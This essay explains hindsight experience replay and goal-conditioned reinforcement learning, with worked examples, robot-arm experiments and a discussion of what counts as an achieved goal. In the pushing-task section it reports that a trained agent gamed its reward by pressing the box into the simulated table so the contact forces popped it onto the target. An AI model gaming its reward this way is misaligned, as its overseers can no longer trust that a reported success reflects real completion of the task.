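# Hindsight relabeling in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, and whether it shows how goals arise from accidents

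## Goals, rewards and accidental outcomes in reinforcement learning

Hindsight relabeling is a technique for training artificial agents on their own failed attempts. When an attempt misses its goal, the training program replaces that goal with one the agent happened to reach, and the agent learns from the attempt as if that had been the aim. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. Most learning algorithms would learn only that the movements did not score. But the same shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player has also learned how to hit the spot where the puck went.

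The hockey example suggests a larger claim, that goals may arise when an agent flails, produces some outcome, and can then aim at that outcome. Flailing here means movement not yet directed at the outcome it produces. The hockey player was aiming at the net, but the shot was flailing with respect to the spot to the right of it. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (2017) describes a similar case, in which a learner tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left, and as a side effect learns how to push it left. On a strong reading of the claim, relabeling is a formal version of something that infants and animals also do. Judging that reading requires a fairly exact account of the algorithm and a careful account of what it means to have a goal.

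### States, actions and values

The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the problem facing an agent that must learn behavior by trial and error. One of the tasks that Andrychowicz and colleagues set illustrates the basic terms. A simulated robot arm must strike a puck on a long slippery table so that the puck slides and stops at a target beyond the arm's reach.

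The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the puck. An *action* is what the agent does in one time step, here four numbers that set where the gripper should move and how far apart its two fingers should be. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from states, and an *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number set by a rule the designer wrote. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

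A *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy has an easy time of it, since it need only take the action with the highest one. The difficulty is in getting them. Q-learning, the classic method, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step. Suppose that the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′. The *Bellman update* then moves the old estimate part of the way toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available:

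Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Say γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The arm's estimate for moving the gripper behind the puck stands at −6, the move earns −1, and the best action from the new position has an estimated value of −3. The bracket comes to −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7, and the estimate moves halfway there, to −4.85. Good news thus travels backward from the end of a successful episode, roughly one step per update.

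A robot arm has a continuum of states, so its Q-values can't be listed in a table, and modern methods train a neural network to approximate them. These methods also store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a *replay buffer* and draw random batches from it for training. Some of those transitions date from much earlier, when the agent behaved differently. In principle this does no harm, because Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, meaning it learns about one policy from experience gathered by another. Its update uses the estimated value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually did next. Where the puck slid after a given hit also doesn't depend on what the agent was trying to achieve.

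### Giving the policy a goal

An agent trained on a single target learns a policy for that target only. A goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) instead chooses an action a based on both the current state s and a goal g from a space of possible goals G. Q-values also take the goal as an argument, so Q(s, a, g) measures how good an action is for reaching g. The goal that the policy receives while it acts is called the *commanded goal*, a term also used in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026).

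Two functions tie goals to states. The *success test* f_g(s) returns 1 if state s satisfies goal g, and 0 otherwise. The *achieved-goal map* m(s) returns a goal that state s satisfies, so f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 for every s. For the puck, a goal is a point in space, the success test checks whether the puck lies within a fixed tolerance of that point, and m(s) is the puck's current position. The goal leaves out the rest of the state, including what the arm is doing, and goals usually leave out most of the state in this way. If a state is a pair of coordinates (x, y) and the goals concern only the first, then m((x, y)) = x. Andrychowicz and colleagues consider the requirement for such a map "not very restrictive", which seems right for the puck.

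The reward then follows from the test. The agent receives −1 at every step until the state passes the test for g, and 0 while it passes:

r = −[f_g(s′) = 0]

where the square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A program that holds the success test can therefore work out the reward for *any* goal on *any* stored transition, including goals that nobody commanded. Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, built this into a public suite of simulated robot tasks. Each observation there carries both the desired goal and the achieved goal, side by side, and outside code can call the reward function again with a substitute. In the tasks with the arm, the tolerance is 5 cm.

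### Why rare success teaches so little

A reward of this kind is easy to write and represents the task accurately, but an agent often learns nothing from it alone. With γ = 0.9 again, a course of action that earns −1 three times and 0 ever after is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. One that never succeeds, in an episode without end, is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − … = −10. Learning depends on the difference between these two values, but an agent that has never passed the test has only received −1. Its updates move every estimate down toward −10, where it stays because −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10. Every action in every state then looks equally bad, so the policy has no basis for preferring one, and more failures don't change this.

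Andrychowicz and colleagues devised a toy problem in which it is easy to calculate how rare success is. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the goal is a target row chosen at random. With 13 bits there are 8,192 possible rows. An untrained agent that makes 13 random flips visits at most 14 of them, including the starting row, so its chance of hitting the target in an episode is at best about one in 585, which is low but workable. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion rows, an episode of 40 flips visits at most 41, and the chance is at best about one in 27 billion. At a thousand episodes a second, the agent would wait an average of at least about ten months for its first reward other than −1.

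Their experiments fit this arithmetic. A deep Q-network, the standard neural version of Q-learning, solved the problem only up to 13 bits. The researchers consider standard algorithms bound to fail beyond 40. They add that methods for encouraging exploration would not help, because the agent already visits plenty of different rows and there are too many to search.

The usual remedy is to *shape* the reward, which means rewarding progress as well as success. In the bit problem, the designer can penalize the agent by its squared distance from the target. Every correct flip then improves the reward, and the problem becomes easy. Outside toy problems, someone has to know what counts as progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project on stacking one brick on another that needed a cost function of five fairly complicated terms, each with a carefully chosen weight. Shaping can also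 push the agent toward a poor method. Plappert and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that has to turn an object. The hand may do better to get a proper grip first, but a reward for closeness to the final angle favors turning at once.

Meanwhile, much of the information in failed episodes goes unused. In each failed episode of the 40-bit problem, the agent reaches about forty rows of bits, and the record lists the exact actions that led to each one.

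### Learning about goals nobody commanded

The thought that an agent might learn about goals other than the one it is pursuing is much older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm called DG-learning for agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination after each errand. It does without rewards. In their place the robot keeps a table of estimated distances: DG(s, a, g) is the expected number of steps from situation s to situation g if it begins with action a and does its best from there. The distance is zero if s already is g. Otherwise, each step the robot takes brings a correction of the familiar form:

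DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α [1 + min DG(s′, a′, g)]

The distance from here is one step plus the shortest distance from wherever that step led.

In a companion paper from the same year, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling observes that this correction depends on how s, a and s′ are related, and that "the goal is relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". The robot can therefore run the correction for every goal in the table after every step, whichever goal it was seeking. This is called *all-goals updating*. Suppose the robot is on its way to the mail room, goes north from the corridor and finds itself in the kitchen. The step may have been worthless for reaching the mail room, but for the kitchen the bracket comes to 1 + 0, so the robot moves its estimate of the distance from the corridor to the kitchen, going north, toward one step. This is the same lesson the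 hockey player learns, stored here as one row of the table.

All-goals updating helps when the goal changes but, as Kaelbling says, does not speed up learning for the goal the agent is pursuing at the time. With changing goals, DG-learning needed an order of magnitude less data than ordinary Q-learning. However, its table grows with the square of the number of situations. A thousand situations and four actions make four million entries, and every step involves work on thousands of them. Kaelbling suggested updating only a subset of goals when the full set requires too much computation. Veeriah, Oh and Singh later tried versions of this with neural networks in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

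A table's second weakness is that it can't generalize between goals. A robot that has learned to reach one spot on a floor has learned nothing about reaching the spot beside it. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the table with one neural network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs. Because nearby goals require similar behavior, the network can generalize from the goals it was trained on to new ones. The update is the Bellman update from above with the goal g added to every term, and the program can apply it to any stored transition paired with any goal.

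Schaul and colleagues tested how well the network generalized to new goals in a small four-room maze. They gave it correct values for goals in three of the rooms, then tested it on goals in the fourth. The resulting policy scored 24% on a scale where random movement scores 0% and perfect behavior 100%. That is far from perfect, but a separate table for each goal would have had no learned values for goals in the fourth room. When the network had to learn from its own experience, training tended to become unstable. In a two-room maze, it still generalized well if it had trained on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs.

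Together, the two ideas let an agent learn about any goal from any step and apply the lesson to similar goals, but they don't specify which goals to pair with which steps. Picking goals at random rarely helps, as in the 40-bit example, because a random goal is almost never the one that a given step achieved. Hindsight experience replay, the 2017 algorithm, instead picks goals that the episode did reach. Another option is to use every goal, as Kaelbling did. Matthews and colleagues built a network that outputs values for all goals at once, and tested its speed in a computer game with 512 goals. It ran only 34% slower than learning about a single goal, whereas relabeling every transition 512 times was 264 times slower than their method. This works for a finite list of goals that someone has drawn up beforehand.

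### Four things "having a goal" can mean

Schaul and colleagues remark in passing that they will "side-step the thorny issue of where goals come from". The claim about flailing is directly about that issue, and it is ambiguous because "having a goal" can mean at least four different things.

An agent *represents an outcome* when something in it, or in its input, stands for that outcome and distinguishes it from others, as three coordinates stand for a resting place of the puck. This is a weak sense of the phrase, since even a map represents many destinations without having any of them as a goal.

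*Competence* is the ability to achieve a goal on command. A taxi driver who knows the city is competent to reach thousands of addresses, but has no interest in most of them. Competence comes in degrees, and an experimenter can measure it by giving commands and counting successes.

When an agent can reach many goals, *goal selection* determines which one it pursues now. In the experiments with the puck, the training program draws a target at random before each episode. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) instead trained agents that pick their own goals, without any external reward. Those agents value no goal above any other, which shows that an agent can select a goal without caring about it.

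The remaining element is *drive*, which makes an agent pursue an outcome without being commanded to and persist when something gets in the way. Drive is distinct from competence, since a person may long to play the violin but be unable to, or play it well years after they stopped wanting to. Inferring drive from results is also risky. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* illustrates this with an example from evolution. To an outside observer, early humans behaved as though they wanted to spread their genes. They actually wanted good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and the difference became visible when their descendants invented birth control. The essay also claims that an AI could pursue a training target without wanting that target in particular, though by its own account it gives very little argument for this.

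*Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022) suggests that people look back on what they have done, ask what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve, and then adopt the answer as a goal of their own. This resembles relabeling, but it would change what a person pursues unprompted rather than what the person can do on request. One of the examples is an experiment in which people who had agreed to display a small sign became much more willing to put a big, ugly one with a similar message in their front yard. On this account, having taken a step toward something becomes a reason to care about it. The evidence is mixed, as tsvibt says, since a good deed sometimes leaves people feeling free to act against the same cause afterwards. The hypothesis is also hard to tell apart from rivals such as a wish to look consistent.

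## Replaying a failed attempt as a success

Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes one change to ordinary goal-conditioned learning. After each episode, the training program adds copies of it to the replay buffer, replacing the commanded goal with one the agent achieved. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, presents this as a formal version of "what humans do intuitively" when we miss one goal, notice that we reached another, and pretend we wanted that one all along. In HER, the pretending takes place entirely in the stored data. The agent doesn't look back on the episode, and its next goal is drawn at random from the same distribution as the last.

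### The procedure

Training repeats these steps:

1. The program draws a starting state and a goal g at random, and commands g.
2. The agent acts for T steps. It mostly follows its current policy for g, with some random variation so that it keeps trying new actions.
3. The program works out the reward for each transition under g, and stores the transition together with g.
4. It picks one or more hindsight goals, usually from among the goals that the episode achieved. The simplest choice is m(s_T), the goal that the final state satisfies.
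5. For each transition and each hindsight goal h, it runs the success test again to find the reward that the same step would have earned under h.
6. It stores a copy of the transition with h and the new reward. The state, the action and the next state stay as they were.
7. Every few episodes, it draws random batches from the buffer, where originals and copies now lie side by side, and uses them to update the Q-values and the policy.

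In the robot arm experiments, an episode lasted 50 steps. One action in five was random, and the program added a little noise to the rest. After every 16 episodes, the program made 40 updates, each on 128 transitions from a buffer that could hold a million. A full run repeated this cycle 10,000 times. On eight processor cores, a run took about two and a half hours for the tasks with a box and six hours for the sliding puck.

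### Why the swap works

A relabeled transition contains nothing false. It records that action a in state s led to state s′, and whether s′ passes the test for h. The swap is legitimate because the goal affects which action the agent chooses, but not what the action then does. Rauber, Ummadisingu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Sparse-Reward Environments with Hindsight Policy Gradients*, make this assumption explicit by writing the probability of a whole episode as a product:

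p(episode | g) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁, g) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

The goal g appears only in the policy's factors. The environment's factors, such as p(s₂ | s₁, a₁), are the same for every goal, so a step the agent took while pursuing one goal is good evidence about what that step does when it pursues another. Assuming this is safe for a puck on a table, but it would fail in a game against an opponent who could see the commanded goal and play to block it.

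The policy's action probabilities do change with the goal, which is why HER needs off-policy learning. If the program had set the hindsight goal from the start, the agent might have acted quite differently. The relabeled episode is therefore a poor sample of the policy's behavior under that goal, and a method that evaluates the policy from the recorded actions would get the wrong result. Q-learning avoids this problem because it uses only the reward and the next state from the record.

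Plappert and colleagues call HER's data "extremely off-policy". The old transitions in an ordinary replay buffer come from an earlier version of the same policy, which usually behaved fairly similarly, whereas HER replaces the goal outright. As a result, the learner can't safely add up the rewards from several recorded steps before relying on its own estimate of the rewards that follow. Doing so would carry information about a success back to earlier actions much faster, but it would also lower the first action's estimated value because of later mistakes that the policy would no longer make. According to Plappert and colleagues, the slow spread of this information often limits the speed of training with HER.

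The robot arm also needs a different learning algorithm, because Q-learning's update takes a maximum over all possible next actions and an arm has infinitely many. Andrychowicz and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy method with two networks. The *critic* estimates Q(s, a, g), and the *actor* is the policy, which takes a state and a goal and outputs an action. In the update, the critic's estimate for the actor's action replaces the maximum, and training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimates. HER changes only the data in the buffer, not the learning algorithm.

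### Three bits by hand

The three-bit version of the bit problem is small enough to work through on paper. The row starts at 000 and the commanded goal is 111. The agent flips bit 3, then bit 1, then bit 3 again, and ends at 100. It has failed, so the program relabels the episode with its final row, 100, as the goal. As in the robot tasks, the reward for each step depends on the state after the action.

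| Step | Row | Action | Next row | Reward for 111 | Reward for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | flip bit 3 | 001 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 001 | flip bit 1 | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 101 | flip bit 3 | 100 | −1 | 0 |

The column for 111 is the same at every step, so it can't tell the agent which flips were useful. The column for 100 contains a success. Let γ be 0.9, and stop counting once the agent reaches the goal. The Q-values for 100 then follow by working backward from the end:

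- In 101, flipping bit 3 reaches the goal at once and is worth 0.
- In 001, flipping bit 1 earns −1 and leads to 101, where the best flip is worth 0. That makes −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.
- In 000, flipping bit 3 earns −1 and leads to 001, where the best flip is worth −1. That makes −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9.

The agent took three flips to make a change that needed one, since the two flips of bit 3 canceled out. A learner that copied its past actions after relabeling would repeat the detour, because flipping bit 3 in 000 was the first step of the recorded route to 100. Q-learning can avoid the detour because it compares the values of actions. Flipping bit 1 in 000 leads straight to 100 and has a value of 0, which is higher than the −1.9 for flipping bit 3.

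However, the agent never tries that flip from 000 in this episode, so it has to learn about it from another one. Suppose that in a later episode it starts at 000, flips bit 1 and then goes on to other states. If the program relabels that first step with 100 as the goal, the step earns 0, and the agent's new estimate favors the direct route. Until then, its behavior depends on its initial estimates. If they were all 0, the update has already lowered the estimate for flipping bit 3, so the agent will prefer the untried flips. If they were all −10, the detour is the best route the agent knows, and it will keep taking it until a random action leads it to a better one.

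The final flip of bit 3 correctly keeps its value of 0, because it is the right move in 101. An agent that starts at 000 and flips bit 1 first never reaches 101.

With 111 as the goal, only the last flip in the same episode was a mistake. The first two each set a bit that the goal required, and flipping bit 2 next would have reached it. The agent can't tell this from the rewards, because all three flips received −1. It can find out only by learning about other goals and generalizing.

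### Correcting the record with weights

Another way to learn from a relabeled episode is to keep an on-policy method and correct for the mismatch. *Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that preceded high rewards. Rauber and colleagues extended them to hindsight goals with *importance weights*. Their agents earn a positive reward for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. The method multiplies each reward under a hindsight goal by one ratio for every action that led up to it:

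π(a | s, hindsight goal) ÷ π(a | s, commanded goal)

Suppose that the policy gave each of the three flips above a probability of 1/3 under the command 111, and would have given them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 under the command 100. The weight on the final reward is (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (1/27) = 0.54. The success counts for about half because the policy would have produced this sequence about half as often under the command 100.

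With these weights, the estimate is correct on average, but in preliminary experiments it made learning unstable, probably because it varied too much between batches. Rauber and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights across each batch, which reduces the variation but adds some bias. With 16 bits, the rescaled version learned well, while the same kind of method without hindsight did no better than chance.

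They also compared it with a deep Q-network using HER, with mixed results. The two performed about equally on 8 bits, and the weighted method did slightly better on 16. HER did much better in a maze of four rooms and also did better in the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. In a simplified version of the arm's pushing task, the weighted method learned and HER didn't, though Rauber and colleagues expect that more careful tuning would have fixed this. They conclude that adding hindsight helped every time, but that choosing between the two methods requires experiment.

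### From 13 bits to 50

Andrychowicz and colleagues report that a deep Q-network could solve the bit-flipping problem only up to 13 bits without HER, but easily solved it for every size up to 50 bits with HER.

Relabeling alone can't explain this. It guarantees that the buffer contains successes, but only for rows the agent happened to reach, and a randomly chosen target is almost certainly not one of them. The network has to learn a rule that holds for all targets, which in this problem is simply to flip a bit where the row and the goal differ. A table with a separate entry for each goal would have gained almost nothing from the same data.

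A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought HER was mostly meant for goals in a continuous space, where knowing how to reach one goal helps with reaching its neighbors. If the goals were unrelated labels, HER might still help somewhat, but an agent that rarely reached the goal of interest would still have a problem. The bit problem isn't continuous, but its goals have a lot of structure in common.

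### Three tasks for a robot arm

The main experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, modeled on a commercial robot. One task was the sliding puck. In *pushing*, the arm had to move a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked. In *pick-and-place*, the fingers were free and the target was in the air, at a height of 10 to 45 cm.

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds. DDPG without HER solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely visited states, a common remedy for poor exploration, led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two. DDPG with HER solved all three almost perfectly, although on sliding it did so only with the best of the rules they tried for choosing hindsight goals.

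The test for success in these results was fairly generous. The object had to finish within 7 cm of the target, or within 20 cm for sliding. The sliding targets lay in a 60 cm square, and a circle of 20 cm radius covers about a third of that area. A NIPS reviewer questioned the 20 cm figure because the puck in the researchers' video seemed to stop much closer to the target.

The reward for pushing also included a penalty for how deeply objects sank into each other, so it was not quite a pure success test. The simulator allowed slight overlap, and the agent had learned to press the box into the table so that the contact forces popped it out onto the target. The researchers stopped this by adding the penalty.

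The pick-and-place result needs a more serious qualification, because half of the training episodes began with the gripper already holding the box. The researchers had recorded one such state and reused it because they couldn't train a successful policy without it. In this experiment, the agent trained with HER learned how to reach a grasp and what to do with it, but it didn't discover grasping from random movement, because the researchers had supplied the grasp.

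The researchers later found that they could drop the recorded state if the target was sometimes in the air and sometimes on the table. Plappert and colleagues adopted this version in their 2018 suite. Neither paper explains why it works. A plausible reason is that the agent can reach targets on the table by pushing the box, so it soon has a reason to keep its gripper nearby, which gives it more chances to grasp the box by accident. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) reran the three tasks without the favorable start and kept the pick-and-place target in the air. HER failed every time on one task, evidently pick-and-place.

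The researchers also ran the same policy on a physical robot without further training, and it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. It had trained on exact positions from the simulator, so small errors in the estimated position of the real box caused failures. After the researchers retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm in its observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5 trials.

The robot experiment had only five trials, and the policy didn't control the real arm directly. A separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image at the start of each trial. The policy then ran in a matching simulation, and the real arm copied the simulated arm's joint angles. The experiment shows that the movements work on real hardware, but it doesn't test whether the policy can react when a real box slips. One NIPS reviewer thought the robot result did little to support the paper's main ideas and suggested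 presenting it more clearly or dropping it.

### One goal, and rewards for getting closer

Hindsight relabeling can help even when a robot only needs to do one thing. When Andrychowicz and colleagues commanded the same goal in every episode, DDPG with HER still did much better than DDPG alone. This makes sense because relabeling produces a variety of goals even when the commands don't, and the agent can use what it learns about them to get closer to the commanded one.

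The agent also learned faster when the commanded goals varied, and the researchers advise training on many goals even if only one matters. The evidence for that advice is weaker because, as a NIPS reviewer pointed out, the two sets of success rates weren't measured on the same goal. The fixed goal may simply have been hard.

A further experiment replaced the success test with shaped rewards, which depended on the object's distance from the target. The researchers tried several formulas, but DDPG solved none of the tasks with any of them, with or without HER. They suggest this happened because a shaped reward measures something other than success, and because it discourages exploration by punishing moves in the wrong direction. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box, because it lost reward by pushing a box it couldn't yet control.

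The comparison doesn't show that HER is better than shaping in general. One NIPS reviewer objected that the researchers hadn't tried *potential-based* shaping, which rewards the agent for increases in a score of how promising each state is and leaves the best policy unchanged. Choosing such a score requires knowledge of useful subgoals, but the reviewer thought that applying HER to anything complicated does too. The reviewer wanted to know which method does better given the same subgoals, and suspected that the choice of subgoals accounted for much of HER's success.

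Shaped rewards also do not always fail completely with HER. In the 2018 experiments of Plappert and colleagues, HER learned from rewards based on distance, although it did better with rewards that marked only success or failure. DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from the distance rewards. Plappert and colleagues suggest that success-or-failure rewards suit HER partly because the critic only has to distinguish successful states from failed ones, instead of approximating a complicated function of positions and angles.

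### Which outcomes to replay

An episode of 50 steps offers up to 50 achieved goals, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four:

- *Final* uses the goal achieved in the last state of the episode.
- *Future* uses k random states that came later in the same episode than the transition.
- *Episode* uses k random states from anywhere in the same episode.
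- *Random* uses k random states from the whole of training so far.

In the three-bit episode, *future* can pair the first flip with 001, 101 or 100, the second with 101 or 100, and the last only with 100. It never pairs a step with a row the agent had already left. *Episode* can do so, for instance by pairing the last flip with 001, which that flip moves away from. *Random* can pair a step with a row from a different episode, which may be unrelated to the step.

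Every rule except *random* solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k. The *future* rule with k equal to 4 or 8 performed best overall and was the only one that came close to solving the sliding task. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that the most valuable goals to replay are those the agent is about to achieve. They also tried replaying goals close to these, but that brought no improvement.

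Too much relabeling can hurt performance. With k = 4, the buffer holds four relabeled copies for each original, so 80% of it is hindsight data. With k = 8, the share is 89%. Performance fell when k rose above 8, which the researchers attributed to the shortage of originals. The originals matter because they are the only data about the goals that someone commands, including failures to reach them. The four-to-one ratio has become standard. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lyu and Sato, 2024) describes HER as relabeling 80% of each training batch with future goals. Later methods choose hindsight goals by more elaborate rules, but *future* is still the usual starting point.

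### HER as a baseline

HER is now a standard method against which researchers measure new ones, and often a component of the new ones too. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, use it in both ways. Their method relabels episodes as HER does and then adds two further influences on the policy. One favors actions that led to a hindsight goal in the past. The other draws the policy for the commanded goal toward a mixture of the actions it would take for goals that the same episode visited. The method builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), another off-policy algorithm. They tested it on the suite from Plappert and colleagues, and compared it with DDPG, with and without HER, and with SAC plus HER. The mean success rates over five seeds were:

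| Task | DDPG | DDPG with HER | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: reach a point | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm: push | 7.0% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Arm: pick-and-place | 3.8% | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Hand: place the fingertips | 0.0% | 23.4% | 17.6% | 75.5% |

HER's scores in the table are probably so much lower than its nearly perfect ones from 2017 because it had less training. An epoch is 2,000 steps in the experiments of Lei and colleagues and 95,000 in those of Plappert and colleagues. If so, the table reflects how much the methods learn from a little experience more than how well they can eventually do. By that measure, relabeling alone leaves a lot of information unused.

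Relabeling also served as the yardstick for speed in the 2026 work of Matthews and colleagues on learning about all goals at once.

### An implicit curriculum

In machine learning, a *curriculum* is a sequence of training tasks that runs from easy to hard, and usually a person has to design it. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that HER produces one automatically. Early in training, the arm moves more or less at random and at best nudges the box, so the hindsight goals lie close to where the box started. The agent learns to move the box to these spots, and because its network generalizes across goals, it also gets a little better at reaching targets slightly further away. When the program sets a distant target, the agent now moves the box further than before, and the places where the box comes to rest become new hindsight goals.

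The commanded goals come from the same distribution throughout training. The only change is in which goals have a success in the buffer. The curriculum therefore consists of the agent's growing competence. The agent never sets itself harder goals or prefers those it has recently learned to reach.

The process stalls if the agent never reaches useful states by chance. If the arm never touches the box, for example, the achieved goal at every step is the box's starting position, so every relabeled transition counts as a success and earns 0 whatever the arm does. The rewards then don't distinguish between actions, and the agent learns as little as it did when every transition earned −1. HER's failure on pick-and-place without a favorable start is a less extreme version of this problem. An agent that only pushes the box fills its buffer with successes on the table, which contain no information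 about lifting.

Distant goals cause the same difficulty. Lyu and Sato, who work on mazes, argue that HER can't fundamentally solve the problem of rare rewards because it still relies on random exploration to reach the goals that matter. The chance of reaching a goal this way falls exponentially with its distance from the start, so when the goals are far away, the agent has only unsuccessful episodes to learn from. Relabeling makes better use of the states the agent happens to reach, but has no direct way of leading it to new ones.

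A NIPS reviewer illustrated the difficulty with a robot learning to kick a ball into a goal. The robot has to walk to the ball, make contact with it and aim. If the program can relabel only the places where the ball came to rest, hindsight helps with aiming but not with walking to the ball. For hindsight to help with the earlier stages, the designer would have to count the position of the robot's foot as an outcome too. The reviewer worried that HER would rarely be applicable without "a tremendous amount of task insight".

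## Deciding what counts as an outcome

The designer decides whether the position of a robot's foot counts as an outcome. Every episode ends with many facts, such as where the box and gripper are, the angle and velocity of each joint, and whether a finger is touching the table. The achieved-goal map m(s) reduces these to the few that can serve as a hindsight goal. Nobody can later command an outcome that the map leaves out, however often the agent has brought it about.

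### What the map keeps

In the pushing task, the map keeps only the position of the box. In the simpler reaching task, which has no box, it keeps the position of the gripper.

What an episode has achieved depends on the choice of map. Suppose the arm swings across the table, misses the box and stops 10 cm to the left of it. This is a successful example of bringing the gripper to that point under the map for reaching, but under the map for pushing, the only outcome is that the box stayed where it was.

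A map can also return less than a full position. If it returned only the distance along one edge of the table, a goal would be a line across the table instead of a spot, and success would become more common. On a table 60 cm square, a box that stops at a random place has about a 2% chance of being within 5 cm of a given spot, but about a 17% chance of being within 5 cm of a given line. However, nobody could then tell the agent where on the line to put the box.

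At the other extreme, the map can return the whole state, so that m(s) = s. The designer then doesn't have to decide what matters, and any state in the record can serve as a goal. But the agent succeeds only if it reproduces everything in that state, including the angle and velocity of each joint.

The difficulty gets worse when the goal is a camera image. An image contains thousands of pixel values, none of which is the position of the box, and a shadow can change many of them while the box stays still. One remedy is to learn a smaller space of goals from the images, as Nair and colleagues did in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018). They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training makes the rebuilt images resemble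 the originals and keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, called the *prior*.

The encoder can then act as the achieved-goal map, since the code of the last camera image is a compact record of how the episode ended. The distance between two codes replaces the distance between the box and its target. The program can also draw a code at random from the prior to get a goal that no episode has reached. Matthews and colleagues list this as one way to choose goals for relabeling.

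An autoencoder learns whatever helps it rebuild the image, which may not be what matters for the task. A robot arm covers far more pixels than a small puck, so a large part of the code may describe the arm. Two images with the puck in the same place can have quite different codes if the arm is in different positions.

### Goals that demand too much

In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) argue that whole-state goals often overconstrain a robot by requiring it to match details irrelevant to the task. They study *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything new during training. Researchers in this field often use whole states as goals because the recordings then need no further labels.

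In one task, a robot arm has to move a cube, and the state consists of 28 numbers. Twelve describe the joints, seven the gripper and nine the cube. The official success test checks whether the cube is within 4 cm of its target, so it uses only three of the 28. An agent that trains on whole-state goals has to match the other 25 as well.

To show the effect, Vélez García and colleagues trained a network to estimate how many steps remained until the goal, then tracked its estimates through an episode in which the arm moved the cube to its target. When the goal was a whole state, the estimate stayed near its maximum throughout, even when the cube reached the target, because the arm's pose did not match the one in the goal state. When the goal was only the cube's position, the estimate fell as the cube approached the target.

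The remedy in *Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling* relies on the fact that reaching a state also achieves every less specific goal that the state satisfies. For example, a recorded state in which the cube is in a corner and the gripper is above it, half open, is a success for "cube in that corner", for "gripper half open" and for both together. If 28 numbers describe the state, there are 2²⁸ − 1, or about 268 million, ways to choose which ones have to match.

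The method therefore splits a goal into two parts. A *reference state* g supplies the desired values, and a *query* q, a row of zeros and ones, marks the coordinates that count. If the query marks n coordinates, a state s′ passes the success test when

(1/n) Σ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the marked coordinates only and ε is a tolerance. A query of all ones brings back whole-state goals.

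During training, the program draws a transition, a reference state, usually from later in the same recording, and a random query. It then applies the test and updates the agent with its existing learning algorithm. Each query marks all coordinates, a random selection or a block of neighboring coordinates, so nobody has to label which numbers describe the cube. The policy receives the full current state, because the right action depends on where the arm is. It also receives the query and copies of the current and reference states, with learned placeholders replacing the unmarked coordinates.

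Vélez García and colleagues tested this on eight tasks from OGBench, a public benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, with five learning algorithms and five seeds each. In the five tasks where a robot arm handles objects, the average success rate was 24.5% with whole-state goals, 55.0% with queries, and 60.6% with a map that the researchers fixed in advance to fit the official task. In two mazes where the state was little more than the agent's position, all three methods scored between 47% and 48%, as one would expect if the benefit comes from ignoring irrelevant coordinates.

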